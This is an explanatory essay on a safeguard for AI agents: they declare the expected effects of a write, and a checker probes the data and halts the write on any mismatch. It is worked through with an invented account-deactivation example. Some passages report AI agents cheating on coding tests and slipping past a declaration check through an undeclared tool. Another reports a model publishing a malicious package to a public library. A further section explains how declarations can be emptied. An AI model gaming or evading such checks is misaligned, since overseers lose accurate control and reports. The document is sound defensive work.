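# Requiring AI agents to state expected effects before acting, and halting on a mismatch

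## What the check is and where its ideas come from

An AI agent that can change databases, files or accounts may change the wrong ones. One safeguard is to require the agent to state, before it acts, how many objects the action will change, which ones, and to what values. A separate program checks that statement with read-only queries and stops the action if the statement doesn't match the data. Most of the ideas behind this check come from software engineering and robotics, and several are decades older than language models.

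*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system in which a large language model (a program trained to produce text) selects and orders the actions. The model acts through tool calls, which are pieces of output in a fixed format that the surrounding software executes, for example by running a database query or sending an email. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) points out that nothing the model works out has an outside effect until it issues a tool call. The tool call is therefore the natural place for a check. The check applies to writes, which are actions that change stored data or the outside world, and not to tool calls that only read.

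### The five steps

An invented example shows the procedure. A company keeps all its clients' accounts in one database table, where each row holds an account number, a client name and a status. One client, Alder, is leaving. An employee gives an AI agent a list of Alder's 214 account numbers and asks it to deactivate those accounts. The agent drafts a command that sets the status to "inactive" in every row whose client name begins with "Alder". But the table also holds 17 accounts of an unrelated client, Alderbrook. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it, so the database would deactivate Alderbrook's accounts too, without raising an error.

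With the check in place, the work goes like this:

1. Declare. The agent records a declaration, a statement fixed before the write of what the write will change and what it will leave alone. Here, the 214 accounts on the closing list go from "active" to "inactive", and every other account stays as it is.
2. Probe. The checking program runs a probe, a read-only query that tests the declaration against the current state of the system. In this case the query finds the rows that the drafted command would select.
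3. Compare. The probe returns 231 rows and the declaration has 214. Such a difference is a mismatch.
4. Write or halt. If the two agreed, the write would go ahead. They do not, so the program halts: it stops the write, and the steps that depend on it, until someone resolves the mismatch.
5. Confirm afterwards. Once a corrected command has run, the program reads the table again and compares what changed with the declaration.

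Ordinary permission controls would not have stopped the first command, because the agent had permission to deactivate accounts. The check caught the error because the number of accounts the agent declared differed from the number its command targeted. If the agent had taken its count from the same faulty search and declared 231 accounts, the numbers would have matched and the check would have missed the error.

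The last step replaces a weak test for completion. According to *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), the most widely used agent frameworks end a step when the agent itself reports that it has finished.

### Preconditions, postconditions and who owes what

The declaration has a form that programmers have used for more than half a century. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that ties a program to what holds before and after it runs. The usual modern version is {P} C {Q}: if P is true before the command C starts, then Q is true when C finishes. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. (Hoare put the braces around the program instead.) A one-line example:

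{x = 4}  x := x + 1  {x = 5}

The command adds one to x. A person can verify the line by replacing x in the postcondition with x + 1, the expression the command assigns to it. Then x = 5 becomes x + 1 = 5, which holds exactly when x = 4, the precondition. Hoare made this substitution an axiom. With a few more rules, for commands in sequence and for loops, a person can prove properties of a whole program from its text without running it.

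The Alder request fits the same pattern:

{the 214 listed accounts exist and are active}  deactivate  {the 214 listed accounts are inactive}

In Hoare's paper, the triple covers only a command that finishes, so it doesn't apply to a write that a timeout cuts off after 90 accounts. This is another reason for step 5. Hoare's rules also assume that evaluating a condition changes nothing, so a probe must not change any data either.

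Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, used the pair of conditions to divide responsibility between the caller, the code that requests a task, and the supplier, the code that performs it. In Meyer's example of a Paris courier, the customer must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 meters, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but has no obligation if the package weighs 9 kilograms. In software, likewise, a broken precondition points to a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition to a bug in the supplier.

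In the Alder case, the employee with the closing list is the caller and the agent is the supplier. If a probe finds that six of the listed account numbers do not exist, the error is in the list, and rewriting the command will not fix it. If the list is correct but the command selects 231 rows, the error is the agent's.

A program can also check its contracts as it runs. Meyer describes this as a way to "call the developer's bluff", because the computer compares what the software does with what its author thinks it does. But in the article he also attacks "defensive programming", the habit of adding tests everywhere just in case, on the ground that every redundant test is more software that can itself go wrong. Eiffel, the language Meyer built around contracts, monitors only preconditions by default, since developers release a library for general use only when they are reasonably confident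 in it. That default makes sense when the supplier is finished code with a track record, but it is much harder to defend when the supplier is a language model.

Meyer also pointed out a timing problem. A caller may test that a queue has room and then insert an item, but if several processors share the queue, another caller can fill it between the test and the insertion. A probe leaves the same gap, because another process may add or alter a row between the count of Alder's accounts and the write. A held write, which the database carries out provisionally and makes permanent only after inspection, narrows that gap.

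### Why "nothing else changes" has to be stated

The postcondition in the Alder triple above can hold even when the agent does the wrong thing. If the agent ran a command that deactivated every account in the table, the 214 listed accounts would be inactive afterwards, so the postcondition would hold. Hoare's own sample program, which divides x by y, has a similar weakness. Its postcondition requires that x = r + y × q, with the remainder r smaller than y. A program that sets x, q and r all to zero satisfies this for any positive y without doing any division. Hoare did call the condition necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

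A frame condition, the part of a declaration that specifies what must stay unchanged, closes the hole. The name comes from the frame problem, a puzzle in early AI research that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: after someone paints an object, it has the new colour, and after someone moves it, it has the new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden. They don't imply that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

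Fixing this by adding a rule for each non-effect, such as that moving an object doesn't change its colour, takes almost M × N extra rules for M kinds of action and N properties. With 50 actions and 200 properties, that is close to 10,000 rules. Software specifications had the same problem. In *"And nothing else"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter attributed the length and clumsiness of many precondition-and-postcondition specifications to having no way to express that a procedure "changes nothing else".

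Planning programs avoided this problem with a default assumption. Notes in SAILDART (1980), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, summarize the rule behind STRIPS, an early robot planner, as "nothing changes except what is said to change". This is reasonable for a planner, but a checker has to find unexpected changes, so it must treat the assumption as a claim that a query can test.

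For a table, the claim that nothing else changes is easy to write. Every row whose account number is not on the closing list keeps the same values after the write, and so does every column except the status in the 214 listed rows. The word "every" replaces thousands of separate rules. Testing the claim is harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the technical frame problem is more or less solved within logic-based AI, but Meyer (2015), in *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, still counted framing among the most vexing open problems in verifying programs. I think these judgments are compatible only if the logician's task of expressing non-change is kept separate from the engineer's task of establishing it. A query on the accounts table will not reveal that the write also sent an email or added a row to the billing table. Such changes, which an action causes but its text does not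 show, are hidden effects.

### Judging one run

Hoare's method aims to prove a program correct for every permitted input before anyone runs it. This is out of reach for most systems that an agent touches, if only because nobody has the full source code. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines runtime verification as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. A monitor reads the sequence of events so far and returns a verdict. It needs no model of the system's internals, so it works on black boxes. Its computation is also easier than that of model checking, which examines all possible runs of a system. However, the verdict covers only the run the monitor has observed, so a correct close of Alder's accounts on Tuesday is no evidence that another client's accounts will close correctly on Wednesday.

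Leucker and Schallhart use three verdicts because the run is usually still going when the monitor judges it. The verdict is false if no continuation of the run could satisfy the property, true if every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. The property determines which verdicts a monitor can ever reach, as three examples from the Alder case show.

| Property | Can the verdict become true during the run? | Can it become false? |
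|---|---|---|
| No account outside the closing list is ever deactivated | No, a later step could still break it | Yes, at the first such account |
| No write happens before a probe has matched | Yes, as soon as a probe matches | Yes, if a write comes first |
| A notice eventually follows every deactivation | No, another deactivation may come | No, a missing notice may still arrive |

A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report "no violation yet" as "true", which Leucker and Schallhart consider misleading. For properties like the one about notices, they split the middle verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The monitor reports "presumably false" while a notice is outstanding.

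A gate in front of a database, however, can only allow the write or halt, so its designer has to decide which it should do when the verdict is inconclusive. Later events are still unknown during any run, so a gate that halted for that reason would let nothing through. A probe that times out also leaves the checker without a verdict, but because the observation is missing. The sensible default in that case is to halt, since the declaration remains untested.

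Runtime verification in the strict sense only detects violations. Leucker and Schallhart also describe an extension that acts on them, so that a system can react to a fault before it turns into a failure. Xiao and colleagues apply this idea to language-model agents. Their software, ContrAgent, translates each rule into a small state machine that follows the agent's tool calls and blocks the first one that would break the rule in a way no later call could fix. One of their examples is a refund policy that requires approval before any refund and caps the amount.

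### Robots that compared the plan with the room

Robotics researchers developed a version of this check much earlier, because a robot's actions can fail in ways that can't be seen in its program. In *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, Munson (1971) argued that a robot must be able to monitor whether its plan is succeeding if its software cannot fully model its surroundings. In *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, Fikes (1971) described a program that did this for a battery-powered vehicle with a push bar and a television camera at the Stanford Research Institute.

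The robot had three lists for each action: the preconditions, the facts the action should make false, and the facts it should make true. STRIPS used these lists to compute the state of the world that should hold before and after every step of a plan. The execution program, PLANEX1, reduced each expected state to the facts that the rest of the plan needed. Before each step, it looked for the latest point in the plan whose needed facts all held and continued from there. If the facts for the final point held, the task was done. If no point qualified, PLANEX1 requested a new plan. Fikes compared these sets of facts to the assertions that Robert Floyd had used to verify programs, in work that Hoare also built on.

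Fikes uses an anticipated run as an illustration, not as an experimental result. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its stored map has three errors: one box is already next to its neighbour, an extra box stands in the way, and a door marked open is closed. The robot bumps into the extra box, photographs it, adds it to the map and tries again. When it doesn't find the first box where the map shows it, it takes another picture, corrects the position and skips the push it no longer needs. At the closed door, the robot can't continue from any point in the plan, so STRIPS finds a route through two other doors.

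This procedure already declares expected effects, compares them with the result, and continues or stops, but it has two gaps that matter for databases. First, PLANEX1 tested only the facts that the plan needed. It had no frame condition, meaning a requirement that everything else stay unchanged, so a robot that knocked over a lamp on its way would have passed every test. Second, the robot learned much of what it knew by acting. Bumping into a box does little harm, but deleting a customer's records to find out whether they were the right ones does more, so the agent's check puts a probe before the write.

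Later systems did more in response to a mismatch. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes adding execution monitoring and replanning to SIPE, another planner from the same institute. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) describes ARTUE, an agent that could also explain surprises and set itself new goals. In a Navy training simulation, ARTUE performed well, and each of its components contributed. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder) classifies the kinds of expectation an agent can check while it acts, and attributes the interest in such agents partly to safety.

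*Goal Reasoning with Goldilocks and Regression Expectations in Nondeterministic Domains* defines an expectation X as an assignment of values to some of the variables that describe the world. A discrepancy exists in a state s if X(v) ≠ s(v) for at least one of the assigned variables v, so a variable to which X assigns no value can never produce one. In these terms, the postcondition gives X its values for the 214 status fields, and the frame condition extends X to all the fields that should stay as they were. A goal-driven agent responds to a discrepancy by explaining it and adopting new goals. The check halts the agent first, because the explanation of an agent that has just drafted a wrong command is a doubtful basis for carrying on.

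### A contract for each action

In all of this older work, someone could write down in advance what the supplier would do. Hoare's paper opens with the claim that all the consequences of running a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. The Stanford robot's programmers wrote the three lists for each action once, and the same lists served for every plan. No one can do the same for a language model, because its behaviour varies between runs and the text it reads can steer it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that the postcondition of a call to a model "never holds by construction". It holds only where the surrounding program checks it.

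Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. For each place, they derived the contract that the task required from a description that left out the existing checks, then compared it with the contract that the code enforced. About 82% of the places had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% enforced the whole required contract. Language-model agents did this analysis with human reviewers at every step, so the percentages depend on what the agents and reviewers thought each task required. In runtime tests, which are firmer evidence, the researchers triggered 38 of the weaknesses and stopped all of them with small code changes that enforced the missing conditions.

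Those contracts are attached to places in the code, so they can only contain conditions that apply every time the code runs. At the place where a model picks the next tool call, a program can require that the chosen tool exists and that the command is well formed. It cannot require that the command touch 214 accounts, because the next request will concern a different client and a different number. Similarly, ContrAgent's refund policy can cap every refund, but it does not contain the right amount for today's customer. In an interview with Artima, Meyer contrasted a test, which checks one case, with a contract, which covers all of them. A declaration has a precondition, postcondition and frame condition like a contract, but it covers only one case, so someone has to produce a new one for every write operation.

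That makes the check less general, but it may make the declarations easier to write. Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies of agent safety, identify specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The Alder declaration needs much less translation because it is a list of account numbers, a count and two status values, but whether models write such declarations more reliably would need separate testing. The check also shares a limit that Dantas and colleagues found in runtime monitoring generally, where guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. An agent could deactivate Alder's accounts exactly as declared and still do harm if an earlier step should have exported the client's data and didn't.

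## Writing the declaration

A checking program can test only what the declaration contains, so someone has to break the intended change into fields that a query can test. A complete declaration for the invented Alder job could look like this:

```
operation:    update
target:       live system, database crm, table accounts
count:        214
identities:   the account numbers on Alder's closing list, version 3
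old values:   status = "active"
new values:   status = "inactive"
unchanged:    every other column of those 214 rows
              every other row of accounts
              every row of billing and notifications
assumes:      version 3 is still the current closing list
              all 214 accounts exist and are active
compare:      exact, on net change
```

The identities field stands for the 214 numbers themselves, which the program copies from the list when it fixes the declaration.

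### What each field is for

Several of these fields already exist in benchmarks that grade an agent by comparing a database before and after a task. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses them for 224 tasks in copies of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Each expected change has a type (added, deleted or updated), a table, conditions on the table's fields and an expected count. The format has no field for the environment or the assumed state, because every test run starts from a fresh, identical copy. On a live system the agent can be wrong about both, so the declaration has to include them.

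The environment is easy to overlook in a declaration. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case, reported by Anthropic, in which testers told the model Claude Mythos 5 that it was working in an offline simulation. A configuration error had left the internet reachable, and the model published a malicious package to a public software library. If the model had declared "offline simulation" as its target, it would only have repeated the testers' mistake. The environment field helps only if the checking program independently checks which system the write will reach.

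A count is useful even when the declaration lists each identity, because the list may be incomplete. If the program that loads Alder's list stops after 200 lines, the declaration will contain 200 correct account numbers and 14 accounts will stay open. A count of 214 exposes this, provided it comes from the employee's request and not from the loaded lines.

Stating old values in the declaration protects information that the write would destroy. Suppose one listed account has the status "suspended" because of a legal dispute. The command would give the right account the right new status but erase the record of the dispute, and only the old value in the declaration would reveal the problem. Plain values are also easier to get right than formal notation. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models write postconditions for code, breaks down 50 incorrect sets of postconditions by GPT-5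 and Claude 4.5 and attributes 54% of them mainly to misuse of the specification language or its functions. More than half of the Java mistakes of this kind involved the notation for a value before the run, which a declaration that lists "active" and "inactive" doesn't need.

The "unchanged" lines are the frame condition. They should cover more tables than the one the agent means to change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) presents EffectMatch, a program that compares a write's effects with the approved ones before making the write permanent. In the paper's database tests, EffectMatch monitored 11 to 13 tables, depending on the task, including some that the task had no reason to touch. In one test, importing customers set off a trigger, a command the database runs automatically when a table changes, which also altered a table of music genres. A frame condition limited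 to the customer table would have missed that change. A frame condition can only cover what is inside the observation boundary, the set of objects and channels in which the checker can detect changes.

The assumed state is the field most likely to cause a false halt, meaning a halt on an action that would have been correct. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has read a data snapshot as validated and ready for release. An audit update would raise the snapshot's version number but leave the snapshot ready. A failed validation would also raise the number, and might make the release unsafe. A check on the version number would halt the agent in both cases.

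The remedy is to declare only the facts that the write depends on, such as "all 214 accounts exist and are active." Declaring that "nobody has changed the accounts table since 9:00" would halt the job whenever a colleague added an unrelated customer. In *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), each proposed action likewise has a list of what must still be current, and a change to anything else does not invalidate the action. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, describe the trade-off in listing the software components that an agent's action relies on. Leaving one out undermines the check, while including too many causes false denials but gives the agent no extra power.

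The Alder declaration uses a version number for the closing list, so correcting a typo in the list's heading would cause a false halt. This is tolerable because the list is short and rarely changes, and an employee can reconfirm it in a minute.

Other kinds of write need other fields. For a change to a code repository, *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists the starting version, the file paths, the old and new contents, file modes, links, renames and the set of paths the change may touch. For a payment, Zhu and Wang suggest the payer, the payee, the currency, the amount, the funding source, the expected state of the ledger and the scope within which a repeated request must not trigger a second payment. Their fields for a message include the channel, the recipients and the classes of data it contains.

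A declaration can be short. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured the damage that agents do in 20 customer-service and IT-support tasks, each with a list of permitted changes. Half of the tasks needed only one rule, and none needed more than three.

### What counts, identities and values each catch

The first Alder command selected 231 rows, so checking the count was enough to stop it. Suppose the agent corrects the command by requiring the client name to be exactly "Alder". The new condition misses six of Alder's accounts, which are entered as "Alder Ltd". It also includes six of Alderbrook's 17 accounts, because someone shortened the name to "Alder" when entering them. The command selects 208 + 6 = 214 rows, so the count matches even though 12 accounts would end up with the wrong status.

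Comparing the declared account numbers with those the command selects reveals the error. Each set has 214 members, but six declared accounts are not selected, and six selected accounts were not declared. Comparing only the totals misses such an error whenever the number of wrongly included accounts equals the number omitted.

When an agent writes to a single object, the count of changed objects is almost useless as a check, because it is one whichever object the agent picks. Nine of Khurdi's 20 tasks depend on telling similar objects apart, such as several contracts that belong to one customer. If the agent corrects the price of the wrong contract, the count still matches the declaration.

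Some errors appear only in the values. If the agent's command set the right 214 accounts to "deleted" instead of "inactive", the count and the identities would both match. The supplement to the EffectMatch paper contains a similar case with money. A customer wants to cancel whatever can still be cancelled in order ORD-7281, which consists of a delivered phone and an unshipped phone case. Zhang and colleagues worked out the approved changes from the request, the order data and the business rules:

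| Field | Before | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the order | partially delivered | partially cancelled |
| Status of the phone case | confirmed | cancelled |
| Refund for the phone case | none | 35 |
| Refund method | none | split |

The researchers then raised the refund in the result to 36. The altered result still cancels the right item in the right order and changes the same four fields, so a count or a list of identities would be the same as for the approved result. The check that compares values rejected it. The researchers add that a bare "cancel order" call doesn't specify which item must stay, how much the customer gets back, or by what method.

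Their other example is an import of 200 customer records. A correct import and one with a single wrong customer name both insert 200 rows into the same table, so comparing counts won't catch the error. Checking identities won't catch it either if the record with the wrong name has the expected customer number. Many databases also assign these numbers during insertion, so there may be no identities to declare beforehand, which leaves only the values to compare.

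| Error | Count | Identities | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name begins with "Alder": 231 rows | halts | halts | halts |
| Name is exactly "Alder": 214 rows, six of them wrong | passes | halts | halts |
| Right 214 accounts, status "deleted" | passes | passes | halts |
| Refund of 36 instead of 35 | passes | passes | halts |
| 200 customers imported, one with a changed name | passes | passes | halts |

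The table assumes that a value check compares each object's values separately, so a value check includes the identity check. It also requires someone to know the right values in advance. This is easy for Alder, where all 214 rows get the same status. It is harder for the refund, which depends on the item's price and how the customer paid. A sensible minimum is to declare identities for every write to existing objects, and values wherever the person or program writing the declaration can work them out independently of the agent's command.

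### How strict the comparison should be

Let O be the set of changes the program observes or predicts, and let D now be the set of declared changes. Exact equality requires O = D. An upper bound limits only the number of changes, |O| ≤ k. Containment requires O ⊆ A, so every change must belong to an allowed set A, but not every change in A has to occur.

Exact equality catches every error in the tables and fields that the program compares. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses it to grade 507 business tasks by comparing the final database with a correct version prepared for each task. The comparison catches a wrong value on the right record, a duplicate record and a change to an unrelated object. If the same object or event can occur twice, D and O must include each occurrence, because two identical refunds would otherwise look like one.

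Requiring exact equality causes false halts when correct results can vary. If the accounts table also recorded when each row last changed, all 214 correct updates would violate the line "every other column of those 214 rows". Pysklo and colleagues therefore exempt such fields by name. In their shopping tasks, Zhang and colleagues ignored the order of cart items and the identification numbers that the system gives to new ones, but still compared the number of items. Delays can also cause false halts, because some services show an update only after a while. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) warns that too strict a check may then make the agent repeat an action that has already worked, and that an incomplete check may accept a partial success as a complete one.

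System administrators often use upper bounds because setting one requires no knowledge of the task. By default, a Microsoft program that synchronizes a company's user directory with the cloud stops before deleting anything if an export would make more than 500 deletions. *Deletion threshold in Office 365 or Azure AD Connect* (2016) describes a false halt. An administrator had deliberately removed a group of over 600 users from the synchronization, but the users remained in the cloud. The administrator tried a full synchronization and a reboot, without success, before noticing a status message about the threshold.

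A limit of 500 would also let the 231-row Alder command through. A limit of 214 would stop it, but would still allow the command with six wrong accounts, or one that changed nothing. Percentages are no better at this scale. The monitoring rules in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) give a warning when a step drops at least 30% of the rows and treat 90% as critical. Deleting 231 accounts by mistake from a table of 10,000 is a loss of 2.3%, too small to trigger either threshold. Bounds are useful against runaway commands, but they shouldn't be the only check on ordinary ones.

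Containment stops every error that touches Alderbrook's accounts, at any scale. Zhu and Wang use it as an "effect ceiling", the set of outside changes that a user's authorization permits. It doesn't catch unfinished work, because a command that deactivates only 90 of the 214 accounts, or does nothing, stays inside the allowed set. Khurdi therefore scores success separately from damage.

False halts occur under containment when the list of permitted changes omits a legitimate one, such as the audit entry that the system writes for each deactivation. Khurdi had a second person review the lists for both missing and excess entries, because a list that is too narrow "fabricates damage just as a too-wide one hides it".

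Khurdi also warns about the subtler mistake of identifying objects by a property that the write changes. Suppose the rule for Alder permits changes to "accounts whose status is active", and the program applies it to the rows after the write. The accounts are inactive by then, so the rule covers none of them and all 214 correct changes look unauthorized. A rule should instead use something the write cannot alter, such as the account number.

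Containment becomes more useful together with a set R of changes that must happen:

R ⊆ O ⊆ A

If R and A are the same, the actual changes must match them exactly. If A is larger, the changes that are in A but not in R may or may not occur. For Alder, R would contain the 214 status changes, and A would contain those plus at most one audit entry for each. A numerical limit can serve as a backup in case the declaration itself is wrong. If the closing list contained 21,400 numbers by mistake, a command that followed it exactly would satisfy the rule, and only the limit would stop it.

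### Net change or every write

The program can record changes by comparing the data before and after the action, which gives the net change, or by logging every write. Suppose the agent runs the first command without a check, notices that it also deactivated Alderbrook's 17 accounts, and reactivates them. The net change matches the 214 deactivations in the declaration, but the log contains 248 writes (231 deactivations and 17 reactivations).

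Whether this should count as a mismatch depends on what happened in between. If Alderbrook's staff could not log in for ten minutes, or if each deactivation sent an email, the writes did harm that the net change doesn't show. If the database applied all 248 writes together at the end and none of them triggered anything else, nobody was affected and a halt would be a false alarm.

Logs can also cause false halts when an agent repeats a write. Setting Alder's accounts to "inactive" twice produces 428 writes but leaves the same final table as doing it once. Such repetitions are often harmless. Zhang and colleagues deliberately duplicated a write in 618 runs, and the final state was still correct in 480.

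Checking net change has a limitation too, because it cannot detect work that leaves the data as it was. Nine of the 206 business tasks in their larger comparison write data but end with no net change. The declared net change for such a task is an empty set, which still rules out any lasting change but cannot show that the agent did the work.

A log of requests records even more than a log of writes. ETAS, the programming language that Tan and colleagues designed for agent systems, has a preview mode that intercepts writes and leaves the files unchanged but still records the requests. A reviewing agent that must never ask to change files can therefore break that rule during a preview, even though there is no net change and the log of completed writes is empty.

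The declaration has to specify before the action whether the check will use the net change or a log of every write, since otherwise someone could pick whichever record happens to match. Net change suits stored values that nobody reads or reacts to before the action ends. A log suits payments, messages and tables with triggers, where each write may have consequences. The Alder declaration uses net change, which is safe only if the database holds the write for inspection and deactivating an account has no effect outside the database.

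### How a declaration becomes empty

A declaration is empty if a wrong result can satisfy it as easily as a right one. The extreme case appears in *Spec-Harness* (2026), a method for grading specifications that language models write. The postcondition "ensures true" accepts every correct result, so it gets a perfect score for raising no false alarms. It also accepts every wrong result, so it scores zero for catching errors. Declarations can lose their content in several less obvious ways:

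- The wording is untestable. "Updates the relevant records" fits 231 accounts as well as 214.
- An option permits everything. The data-processing contracts in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* have a row-count rule with the values SAME, LESS, GREATER and ANY. ANY accepts every outcome, and LESS is hardly stronger, because deleting one row and deleting all of them both satisfy it.
- A missing detail turns into a wildcard. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, have each tool declare what it reads and writes, for example one particular calendar event. If the event's number is unknown when the program analyses the call, the declaration covers every event.
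- The list of identities is empty, perhaps because a file failed to load. "Every listed account is inactive" is then true, since there is no listed account that could make it false.
- The exemptions include the field that matters. If a designer adds the status column to the ignored fields to silence a false halt, the Alder declaration no longer tests the deactivation.
- The declaration repeats the command's own error, as a count of 231 taken from the same faulty search would.

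This last kind of repetition may be more common than vagueness when a model can see the command while writing the declaration. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that wrongly accepted faulty programs. For each of the three models tested, more than half of these specifications had followed the error in the code, and the rest were too weak. The share that followed the error was about 82% for GPT-5.5.

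Rules about form do little to prevent empty declarations. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) requires a coding agent to choose one of seven action types before each shell command and to give a reason of at least 20 characters. "Updates the relevant records" would meet that minimum, with 28. In tests on programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, agents cheated in 49 runs. Comparing the declared types with actual file changes contradicted the agent in only 3 of them, partly because in 33 runs the agents cheated through a file-editing tool. The software assigns that tool's type itself, so the agent made no declaration of type to check. The written reasons disclosed the cheating in 44 runs, but it took two human raters to establish that. Free text of this kind helps an investigator afterwards, but it contains very little that an automatic check can compare.

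A designer can test whether a declaration rules out wrong results without touching the database. *Spec-Harness* measures the strength of a postcondition by slightly altering correct results and counting how many of the altered results the postcondition rejects. For Alder, the designer would take the expected result and replace one account number, set one status to "deleted", leave out one account, or add a row to the billing table. The declaration at the start of this section rejects all four versions, but it rejects the added billing row only because its frame condition includes the billing table.

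## Choosing who supplies the expectation

The Alder declaration can expose a wrong command because its 214 account numbers come from the closing list, which existed before the agent wrote any command. If the agent instead copies a count of 231 from the search it is about to use, the check only compares that search with itself.

What matters is how often the declaration contains the same error as the command:

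missed errors = wrong commands × share of them whose error the declaration repeats

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent writes a wrong command in 2% of jobs. If it copies the declaration from the command, all 2% get through. If the declaration comes from an independent source that is also wrong in 2% of jobs, at most 0.04% get through, or one job in 2,500. But if half of the wrong commands come from a misreading of the request that also affects the declaration, at least 1% of jobs go wrong unnoticed, however careful the declaration is in other respects.

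### The case against letting the agent declare

Zhang and colleagues separate three jobs in EffectMatch: the task owner or the application supplies the approved changes, an interface to the database records the actual changes, and EffectMatch compares them. They argue that if the agent derived the approved changes from its own call, or reported the actual changes itself, the check would be only "self-attestation". The check tests the agent and its command, so neither should determine which changes are approved. The source of the approved changes matters even when the actual changes match them. When its test of an approval's source was switched off, EffectMatch accepted all 20 approvals from an untrusted source.

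Letting the agent report the actual changes is a more serious mistake than letting it derive the expected changes from its command, because the agent can leave out any change it didn't notice. If it only derives the expected changes, they can still be compared with the database's own record. In an example from the paper, an agent sets an invoice to "paid" and a trigger also adds a row to a table of notifications. An expectation copied from the command would list only the changed invoice, so the comparison would reveal the extra row. A copied expectation can therefore help catch hidden effects if something other than the agent observes them, but it can't catch a command that selects the wrong rows, because it contains the same selection.

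An agent can do better than copying if it writes the declaration from the request, before it drafts the command. Suppose it reads the closing list, declares that it will deactivate those 214 accounts, and then carelessly writes the search for names beginning with "Alder". The probe finds 231 rows and the program halts the write, even though the agent wrote both the declaration and the command. An agent's prediction can therefore expose slips, meaning commands that don't do what the agent intended, and this is the best reply to the self-attestation argument.

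An expectation written by the agent can reveal that a command doesn't do what the agent intended, but not that the agent misunderstood the request. If the agent wrongly believes that Alderbrook is a branch of Alder, it will declare 231 accounts and select 231 accounts, and the two numbers will match.

This benefit shrinks if the model sees the command before writing the declaration. In the study of model-written specifications, models that could see faulty code often copied its error into the specification. The agent should finalize its declaration before it drafts the command, or a fresh session of the model should write the declaration without seeing the command. The agent also shouldn't be able to rewrite the declaration after a halt.

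### Errors that author and checker share

In the 1980s, engineers already treated disagreement between separately written programs as a warning. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for traffic control around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed. Both systems halt on a mismatch, and both depend on the two programs rarely failing together.

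To test that assumption, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been tested on several million.

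The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. If they had failed independently, the chance that more than one would fail on a given case would be

P(more than one) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. Both follow from the programs' individual failure rates, and they imply fewer than 130 such cases in a million. There were 1,255, and on two of them eight programs failed together. Nor could a shared classroom explain this, since programs from different universities also failed on the same cases.

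About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. In one fault that was not shared, a programmer had typed y[i] instead of y[j]. One shared fault occurred in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180. Another four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed these shared faults on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification.

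The wrong index is a slip, and a separate statement of what the line should do could have exposed it. But a programmer who doesn't think of the 180-degree case will probably leave it out of a check too. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily, leaving the common misconceptions. If that is also true of agents, a mistake in a command that runs without an error message is more likely to be one that the agent's own declaration would repeat.

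A second version could still have exposed many of the failures in the experiment. By my count from the published figures, about 80% of all individual failures happened on cases where the other 26 programs were right, although one unusually bad program accounts for about half of all failures. The researchers also counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results for a case was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same case in different ways, and comparing them would still have shown a difference.

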